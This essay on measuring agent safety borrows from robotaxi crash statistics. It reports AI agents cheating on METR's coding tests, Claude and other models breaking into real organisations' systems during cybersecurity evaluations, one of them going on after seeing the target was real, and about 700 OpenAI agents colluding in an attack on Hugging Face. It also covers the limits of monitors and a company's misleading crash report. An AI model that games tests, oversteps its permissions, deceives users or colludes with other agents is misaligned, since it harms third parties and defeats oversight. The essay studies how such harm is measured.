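A month of driving is enough to show that a release still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If Waymo's own injury rate had doubled, a one-sided test at 95% confidence that treats the past rate as exact would have about an 85% chance of detecting the change in a month's data. For a 25% rise, the chance would be only about 18%. A month with no serious injuries would rule out only rates above 0.18 per million miles, a limit barely below the human rate of 0.21.

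Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would reduce statistical power, and points out that studies of automatic braking often combine systems from several manufacturers. Recent miles also make up more of the total because the fleet has grown, with 37% coming from the first half of 2026.

This is a good way to measure how many crashes Waymo has prevented so far, but it can hide a recent drop in safety. If the cars had been as dangerous as human drivers throughout June 2026, they would have had 63 injury crashes instead of 11, but the combined reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 77%.

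Waymo treats the safety of a new release as a separate question and says it tests each candidate against set criteria before release. Those tests are therefore the main protection against a bad update, but they evidently did not stop the one in August 2025.

Waymo also says more mileage will let it study shorter periods. It already has enough for injury crashes, since three months of driving would have about an 80% chance of revealing a 50% rise. Outsiders would find it harder to compare releases, because a version with many crashes may simply have driven the most miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* found only three version labels in Waymo's federal crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, and had to estimate the mileage behind its crash rates from Waymo's totals for each city.

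### Freeways, floods and new cities

Waymo's results give some idea of how well a crash rate measured in one city predicts the rate in another. The table shows injury crashes per million miles on surface streets.

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
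| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's highest rate is 1.7 times its lowest, while the highest human rate is 3.4 times the lowest. For a sixth city with similar streets and weather, a reasonable guess for Waymo's rate would be between 0.5 and 0.9. Assuming an 82% reduction would be riskier, because the reduction depends on how often local drivers crash and how completely the police record those crashes.

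A formal forecast is much less certain. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* predicts the rate of reported crashes of all kinds in new cities from their similarity to existing ones. Its 95% range is 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.045 to 11.3 for Miami, a 250-fold spread. The central estimates are also doubtful, because they lie between about 0.7 and 1.2, while the lowest rate in the four cities used to build the model was 2.9.

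These comparisons all concern similar driving, but freeways introduced hazards that the surface-street record did not cover. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also filed by Waymo, describes five separate events in Phoenix on 19 April 2026 in which Waymo's cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

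Waymo stopped its freeway service, changed the software and began resuming service on 25 June. Less than five months later, three more cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*, 2026).

Experience with similar-looking hazards had not prevented this. In SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026), Waymo says its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. If most of those trips through construction zones are on city streets, they provide little evidence about how the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

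Waymo's cars had a similar weakness with floods on faster roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, in effect narrowing the operational design domain to what the car could safely do.

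This response is sensible but relies on knowing where the floods will be. A month later, several Waymos were caught in floodwater in Atlanta and one had to be recovered, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas.

Snow, which Waymo's data do not cover, may be the next test, because the company now carries passengers in Denver.

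### When many cars fail together

The seven cars that entered the construction lanes on 18 May ran the same generation of software and made the same kind of mistake. Counting them as seven independent failures would overstate the evidence about how often such days occur.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a set of related ones. If incidents come in groups with a shared cause, and m is the number in each group, the effective number is

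(Σm)² / Σm²

Waymo's filing lists one incident on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May, or 13 in total. If each day is a group, the effective number of independent incidents is 13² / (1² + 5² + 7²) = 169 / 75, or about 2.3. The 13 incidents therefore provide little more information than two unrelated ones would. Even 2.3 may be too high, since both April groups involved cars ignoring closure signs in Phoenix.

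The correction matters much less for Waymo's overall injury rate. Its 183 injury crashes are spread over five areas and several years, and most seem to involve another vehicle hitting the Waymo. If every crash shared a cause with one other crash, the margin of error would grow from about 14% to 20% of the estimate, which is still much smaller than the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

More seriously, a crash rate leaves out failures that could affect the whole fleet but have not yet caused a crash. During a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic because the traffic lights were out (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). A blackout confuses human drivers too, but Waymo's cars share one program, so the same fault can affect all of them at once. Blocked streets are especially dangerous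 during an emergency, when fire engines and ambulances may need to get through.

Exposure to failures like this should be measured in time rather than miles. If a fleet has operated for three years without one, the rule of three excludes only frequencies above one a year, whether the fleet drove 3 million miles or 300 million in that time.

A cyberattack or a faulty update could be much worse than a blackout. Suppose one caused 1,000 injury crashes in a single night once every ten years. At its recent pace, Waymo's ordinary driving would produce about 1,350 injury crashes over a decade, so that one night would raise the total by nearly three-quarters. In most years, though, the published crash rate would not reflect this risk.

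Companies can reduce this risk by releasing software gradually. Waymo installed the school-bus correction in stages over twelve days, which would have given it a chance to notice a problem before every car was affected. Gradual release protects against some bad updates but would not help in a blackout, and an attacker would have no reason to proceed gradually.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

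The best-known robotaxi crash shows that regulators also judge how a company behaves afterwards. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. In a crash table, this counts as one serious-injury crash, which a human driver started.

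Three weeks later the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials video only up to the initial stop, leaving out the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report that omitted the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following month.

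The suspension would have been easier to avoid, or at least to reverse, if Cruise had been open about what happened. Its conduct also matters to anyone using crash rates, because operators supply most of the information about these crashes. A regulator who can't trust a company's account of one crash has reason to doubt the others.

### Different questions need different evidence

The crash rate is very good evidence for a city deciding whether more Waymo driving on the same streets would reduce injuries. The reduction is so large that moderate errors from combining releases or from related crashes would not reverse it.

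A regulator deciding whether this month's software may use the freeway needs to know things a crash rate doesn't show, such as whether the cars recognise a closed lane and what they do when a patrol car slows the traffic. Operators could publish rates for some behaviours, such as illegal passes per school-bus encounter or wrongful entries per construction zone encountered, if they disclosed the number of encounters as well as the incidents. But a fleet-wide failure that has never happened can't be counted, so its risk has to be judged from the engineering and argued in a safety case.

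California will lift its freeway ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults that led to the ban. Driving millions more miles on city streets without a crash would not meet that condition.

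## What could be counted for an open-ended agent?

For an agent, the equivalent of crashes per mile would be the number of harmful events divided by some amount of work. Agents usually leave detailed logs, so a company can easily look up how many files its agent opened yesterday and how many emails it sent. The company would still have to decide which of these numbers to divide by and which events were harmful.

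### Tasks, tool calls, hours or tokens

The most natural unit is the task, meaning whatever the user asked for. A smaller unit is the tool call, a single use of a tool, such as opening a file or sending an email. The company could also count the hours the agent works or the tokens (fragments of text) that its language model reads and writes. The table compares two invented tasks.

| | Find a lost contract on a shared drive | Pay a supplier's invoice |
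|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Tool calls | 200 | 4 |
| Working time | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Tokens | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| A bad result | Nobody finds the contract | $50,000 goes to a stranger |

The search counts as 50 times as much exposure as the payment if exposure is measured in tool calls, 30 times as much if it is measured in working time, and the same amount if it is measured in tasks. None of these units gives the payment more weight, although the payment is much more dangerous. A company could lower its agent's rate of harm per tool call just by having it do more searches between payments.

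Miles also differ in risk, but less than an agent's actions do. The rate of fatal crashes per mile differs sixfold between weekend nights and weekday daytimes, which is small compared with the difference in risk between a file search and a bank transfer.

Differences in risk between tasks would matter less if the mix of tasks stayed the same. A company whose agent only processes invoices could learn a lot from the agent's rate of harm per task. Comparing two companies, or one year with the next, is harder because the mix of tasks differs.

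The best public data on the mix of agent actions come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

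Suppose all serious harm comes from irreversible actions. If these rose from 0.8% to 1.6% of tool calls as agents moved into finance and medicine, serious harm per tool call would double without any agent getting worse.

One could try to weight each call by its risk. Anthropic had Claude score the calls from 1 to 10. Routine checks that a system was running averaged 1.1, meeting reminders 1.7, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. But Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, so a call scored 4 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one scored 2. The highest score is also only ten times the lowest, while a payment could do a thousand times as much damage as a search. Autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged only 2.2, less than giving out fire-safety information.

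A more promising approach is to divide the count of each kind of harm by the number of opportunities for it, as with illegal passes per school-bus encounter. A company could measure wrong payments per payment, or mistaken deletions per deletion. These rates are sensible, and the logs contain the denominators. But they cover only the hazards that somebody thought to list, and an open-ended agent may cause harm in other ways.

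Time is also a poor unit, because an agent's harm per hour depends on how fast it works. Anthropic offers a mode for Claude Code, its programming agent, that generates output 2.5 times faster. An agent that switched to it could do the same work with the same mistakes and cause up to 2.5 times as much harm per hour.

Some units are also hard for the developer to count. Anthropic can count sessions in Claude Code, and has analysed about 400,000 of them from about 235,000 people. But when customers build their own agents on its models, it can count the agents' tool calls but not their tasks, because it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session.

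### Supervised and unsupervised work

Miles driven with a safety driver were a poor guide to driverless safety, and agents present a similar problem when humans are involved in their work. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73% of the sampled tool calls. The other 27%, about 270,000 calls, are the closest equivalent to rider-only miles. This split is imprecise in both directions, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and a customer may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

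The unsupervised calls also tend to involve harder tasks. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A low rate of harm on supervised calls might therefore reflect easy tasks, the supervisor's help, or both.

Interruptions are the closest equivalent to disengagements, but ranking agents by how rarely people interrupt them would repeat the mistake of ranking test cars by disengagements. New users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, probably because experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplies missing technical context or corrections. Users also interrupt because the agent is slow or they already have enough help.

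### Three answers from one test

After choosing a denominator, someone still has to decide which events to count in the numerator. This takes some judgement even for crashes, as when IIHS estimated which ones an ordinary person would have reported to the police. But people seldom disagree about whether two vehicles touched, whereas they can disagree even about whether an agent succeeded.

In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR does this by giving the model over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

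GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited faults in the test or used forbidden strategies. The detected cheating rate was higher than for any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. The result depends on what one does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
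| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and repeating the test wouldn't settle which is right, because the disagreement is about how to classify the runs. By comparison, correcting for unreported injury crashes changes Waymo's rate relative to human drivers by a factor of only about 1.4.

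The time horizon probably exaggerates the problem, since it depends heavily on a few very long tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of those tasks. A simple success rate would have changed much less, but it would still have changed. METR can also only reclassify the cheating it detects.

How to count cheating also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An employer who wants honest work should count it as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model could do if it ignored the rules might reasonably count some cheating as evidence of skill.

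Deciding whether an action was harmful takes the same kind of judgement. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of old customer records to free space. The deletion is useful if nobody needs the records and a serious loss if the company is legally required to keep them, but the log entry is the same in both cases.

### When an AI model does the counting

Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls because no human team can read a million transcripts closely, and privacy restrictions prevented Anthropic from inspecting its customers' data by hand. This is a reasonable way to study common behaviour, but when harm is rare, even an accurate classifier can give a very inaccurate count.

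Suppose one session in a thousand contains real harm, and a model judging the sessions catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million sessions, it will flag 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. The total of 10,890 flags is about eleven times the true number of harmful sessions, and only about one flag in twelve is correct.

Reviewers could reread the flagged sessions and remove the false alarms. Finding the 100 harmful sessions that the judge missed is harder, because they are scattered among 989,000 unflagged ones. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

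### Harm that nobody has noticed

An agent can do serious harm that nobody notices for months, whereas an airbag deployment is hard to overlook. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its own agents, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

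The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anyone calculating an incident rate at the end of June would have counted zero incidents.

Even after the discovery, the numerator is uncertain. The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs affected the same organisation. In one incident, harmful software published by an agent ran on 15 real systems. Counting incidents gives one per 47,000 runs, with a 95% interval from about one in 227,000 to one in 16,000 if the incidents are independent. Counting the runs involved gives one in 23,500.

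The denominator is uncertain too. Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but the incidents happened because a misconfiguration had left a connection open. If, for example, only 1,000 of the runs had an open connection, the rate among those runs would be three in a thousand.

People may also dispute what kind of failure each incident was. Claude had been told in its instructions that its surroundings were simulated and offline. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. That fairly describes how the incidents began, but one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially lasting eight weeks.

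Counting every crash avoids most arguments about blame. For an open-ended agent, one could similarly count every unauthorised entry into a real organisation's systems, no matter who was at fault. This would be a good outcome measure because investigators who saw the full logs would usually agree about whether an entry had occurred. Its weakness is that an entry would be counted only if somebody looked for it.

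Other harms are harder to trace to an agent even when somebody finds them. An agent might leave a security flaw in a login page, and several people and other agents may have rewritten the page by the time an intruder uses the flaw. The company might then struggle to establish who introduced it.

### Incident lists

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects known cases and scores each one for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. METR counts 25 incidents with elements of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

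The list shows what agents can do, but like the federal crash reports, it has no denominator. If the list doubled next year, that might only be because companies had used twice as many agents or searched their logs more carefully.

METR also notes that no agent on its list took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list.

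Some companies can use the number of monitored runs as a denominator. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and had about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. Even if only 10 million of those runs were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of top-level alerts below 0.3 per million. That bound applies to misconduct only if the monitor would have recognised the misconduct.

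### How often do office workers cause harm?

Suppose an agent sends one payment in 20,000 to the wrong account. To know whether this is good, a company needs the error rate of the clerks who used to make the payments. Nobody seems to publish error rates for ordinary office work that could be compared with an agent's. Firms may record their worst mistakes, but those records don't include the number of payments or emails that went well, and employees can often correct small errors without telling anyone.

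METR's tests include a human benchmark, but it measures how long the tasks take people, not how much damage people do while doing them. Anthropic makes a more direct comparison. It thinks a human participant who went to the same lengths as one of its agents would probably have realized that the exercise had extended into the real world. This is plausible, but Anthropic reports no test of people in the same situation.

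An experiment could provide the human benchmark for common mistakes, but not for rare ones. Suppose employees cause serious harm in one task in 10,000. As in the RAND calculation, estimating that rate to within 20% takes 96 harmful events, which would require 960,000 tasks, or more than 500 years of full-time work at an hour per task. Showing that an agent is no worse would take about 30,000 independent tasks without harm, and many copies working in parallel could finish those quickly, so measuring the human rate would be the slow part.

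A large employer could build a benchmark from its own records instead. It would have to decide whether to include fraud, a similar choice to Waymo's benchmark including drunk drivers. Including fraud would raise the human rate and make it easier to beat. The employer would also have to compare people and agents with similar permissions, since a junior clerk who can't approve large payments has little chance to misdirect one.

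For some work there may be no human performance to compare with. If an agent checks 10,000 old contracts that nobody would have paid a person to read, any harm it does adds to the harm people would have caused.

### New models every few months

A rate is most useful while the system it was measured on is still in use. When Anthropic published its study of agents in February 2026, it had recently added a fast mode to Opus 4.6. By the end of July it had introduced Opus 4.7 and then Opus 5. Opus 4.7 was already the oldest of the three models in Anthropic's review of the cybersecurity incidents.

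Those three models reacted differently when they met signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected it but reasoned its way back to believing they were simulated. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but they are enough to show that one can't simply assign an old model's rate to its successor.

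The model is also only part of the agent. Anthropic says it improves Claude Code daily, and each customer can change the tools, permissions and instructions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so people were probably giving the agent different work or more freedom.

Rapid replacement would be a smaller problem for agents than for cars if all harm showed up promptly. Waymo can learn little about serious injuries from a month of driving, whereas a popular agent might complete millions of tasks before it is replaced. Three million independent tasks without serious harm would give an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of about one serious harm per million tasks. But if a security hole took a year to discover, it would be counted only after several newer models had replaced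 the one that caused it.

### When 1,200 agents count as ten

Millions of tasks are also less informative than they sound if the agents share faults. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, much as seven Waymos drove into the construction lanes on one day. The calculation for those cars treated all the incidents on a day as having a single cause. A more general formula allows the connection to be partial:

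effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of agents, m is the number in each group that shares a situation, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents in a group. The agents are independent when ρ is 0, and each group counts as a single observation when ρ is 1.

Suppose ρ is 0.1, which sounds small. If each agent has a 1% chance of causing harm, then learning that one agent in the group has done so raises the chance for any other from 1% to about 11%. For 1,200 agents the result depends heavily on the grouping:

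| Grouping of 1,200 agents | Effective sample size with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| All in different situations | 1,200 |
| 120 groups of 10 | 632 |
| 12 groups of 100 | 110 |
| One group of 1,200 | 10 |

The last row comes from 1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.1). If none of the agents in that single group caused harm, a naive use of the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.25%. Ten independent runs without harm would put it only below about 26%.

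Adding more copies to the same group hardly helps. With 12,000 agents the effective number is still about 10, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. Testers would learn more from a hundred different situations than from another 10,000 copies in the same one. The correlation ρ = 0.1 is only an illustration, and the value for real agents might be much lower or higher.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, shows how much the choice of what to count can matter. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them made contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and about 700 of these took part in the attack.

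Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, and a standard calculation gives a margin of error of only 3 percentage points. But the agents were exchanging messages, and many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so their 700 decisions were far from independent. The denominator is also debatable. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 3.5% took part.

To estimate how often such attacks happen, it is best to count this one as a single event. The matching exposure would be the number of large tests OpenAI had run, or the time it had spent running them, rather than the number of agents. The figure of 700 is better treated as a measure of the attack's size, like the number of cars in a pile-up.

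Even the single event is hard to assign to one model. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, says an unreleased OpenAI model was the main one involved and estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. A safety record for GPT-5.6 Sol could reasonably include the whole attack, 5% of it, or only the actions of its own copies.

### Ten runs out of 122

One recent set of tests provides both a numerator and a denominator. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven AI models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

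The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. A two-sided 95% interval, calculated the same way as for Waymo's serious crashes, runs from 4.0% to 14.6%.

The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Total runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 3% |
| Five other models | 0 | 44 | 0% |

More runs of Mythos 5 would have raised the overall rate, so the 8.2% mostly reflects AISI's choice of models. Even the 21% is imprecise, with an interval from about 10% to 36%.

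The runs were not independent either. Some agents found and used what earlier agents had left behind, and most of the unsanctioned actions came from a single sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs gave only as much information as 61 independent runs, the overall interval would widen to roughly 3% to 18%.

The outcome also needs a definition. AISI counted 19 separate actions in the ten runs, but its investigation found no resulting real-world harm. If the outcome is harm, the count is zero out of 122, with an upper bound of about 2.5% on the rate.

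None of these figures estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The task was to break into a simulated network, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI also doesn't know to what extent the agents believed the exercise was fictional. The 95% interval accounts for chance variation between repetitions of the same test, but not for changes in these conditions.

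Converting the result into a rate for ordinary use, as importance sampling does, would require knowing how often such conditions occur in ordinary use, and nobody knows that. An 8.2% rate would add 82 cases per million ordinary runs if similar conditions arose in one run in a thousand, but only 0.08 if they arose in one run in a million. Ordinary use would also produce other kinds of failure, and a cybersecurity challenge provides almost no information about those.

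## Can tests before release predict how often an agent will cause serious harm?

Developers can already forecast before release how often a chatbot will misbehave in some common ways, usually to within a factor of two to five. Serious harm by agents is much harder to forecast because it is rarer and depends on the tools and systems the agent can reach. The forecasting methods are closely related to those used for cars. Some make rare failures more frequent in tests and then adjust the estimate to account for this, and others replay recorded use with the new model in place of the old one.

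### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simplified version of the problem. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and in these experiments it always produced the token with the highest score. The paper estimates how often the model would produce a particular token given random input, such as a jumble of Spanish words or fragments of Python code.

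The test used tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was then allowed only 65,536 runs. In that many random runs, a one-in-a-million output has about a 6% chance of appearing at least once.

Two of their methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs that raised the target token's score. Two others extrapolated from the model's activations, the internal numbers it uses to calculate the scores. The better of these split each activation into two parts, roughly the part that raises the target token's score and everything else. Pairing every first part with every second part produces about 4.3 billion artificial runs from 65,536 real ones, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, the same kind of assumption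 that Butler and Finelli distrusted in separately written software.

Importance sampling gave better estimates, but it fails if it can't find any input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a string that looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is practically impossible, but you can estimate the string's probability by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton hope activation methods will eventually do something similar for language models.

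Wu and Hilton used models with at most four layers, and each rare event was a single token. They acknowledge that the dangerous behaviours people worry about usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, on the same small models, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

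Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into stages. If there are nine stages and each has a one in ten chance of being reached from the one before, the event has a one in a billion chance of happening, but each stage is easy to observe in runs that reached the previous one. The method reduced the bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. An auditor who mainly fears missing a catastrophe might still prefer the method that overestimates.

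Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers rather than single tokens in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a question thousands of times and then answer it. The researchers put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 attempts at each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

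To avoid so many attempts, they adjusted the model's activations to make a version that refused less often. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe version. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 5% chance of containing any harmful answers.

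As with cars, the method can miss failures that the altered version seldom produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this "under-coverage" and tries to reduce it by changing the model's parameters instead of its activations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of an unsafe version, and shifts computing effort to the most informative answers while they are still incomplete.

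Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. Their formula for longer exchanges multiplies the weights from all the turns together, and long products are unstable. If the unsafe version makes each step of a harmful run 5% more likely, a 200-step run becomes about 17,000 times as likely and a 300-step run more than 2 million times as likely. A few runs could then dominate the estimate, so an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls would be much harder to assess than a chatbot that answers one question.

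### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 queries and sees no harmful answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use such a test to forecast the risk from a larger set of queries. The method estimates an elicitation probability for each test query, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to forecast how high they will go among many more queries.

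The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

−ln Q(n) = K × n^(−k)

where K and k are constants fitted to the test. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same fraction. The table shows an invented example in which that fraction is two-thirds.

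| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The developer would probably have seen nothing wrong in the test, but in a deployment of 100,000 queries, we would expect about one query to have at least a 1-in-60 chance of triggering the behaviour on each attempt.

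Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried this on queries that a model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the most effective query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit such instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

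The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. This improvement is useful because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. Most of these results concern the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

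They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was only about 5 percentage points, but choosing an option in a quiz is very different from acting on it with real tools.

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If one query in 50,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail half the time, such as a request in a rare dialect, a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about two. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none, and the forecast would then be the same as if they didn't exist.

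How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts for unseen queries, but they randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions between the test and the simulated deployment. This made the two sets far more alike than a laboratory's test queries and its future customers' queries.

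### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an older model in service can test a new model on a sample of real queries from its users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool.

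After release, the researchers applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations, a check that the robotaxi simulations lacked. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last release, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model came out.

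When the rate of a category of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that caused trouble in the past, cover only some of the categories. In those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time.

A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, but this is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Even the predecessor's rates would correlate well with GPT-5.4's. The simulation is most useful when a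 new model behaves differently from the old one. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been that the simulated software environment differed from the real one, not a change in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

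That is encouraging for chatbots but less so for agents, whose next step may depend on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the simulated session was chosen only 11.6% of the time.

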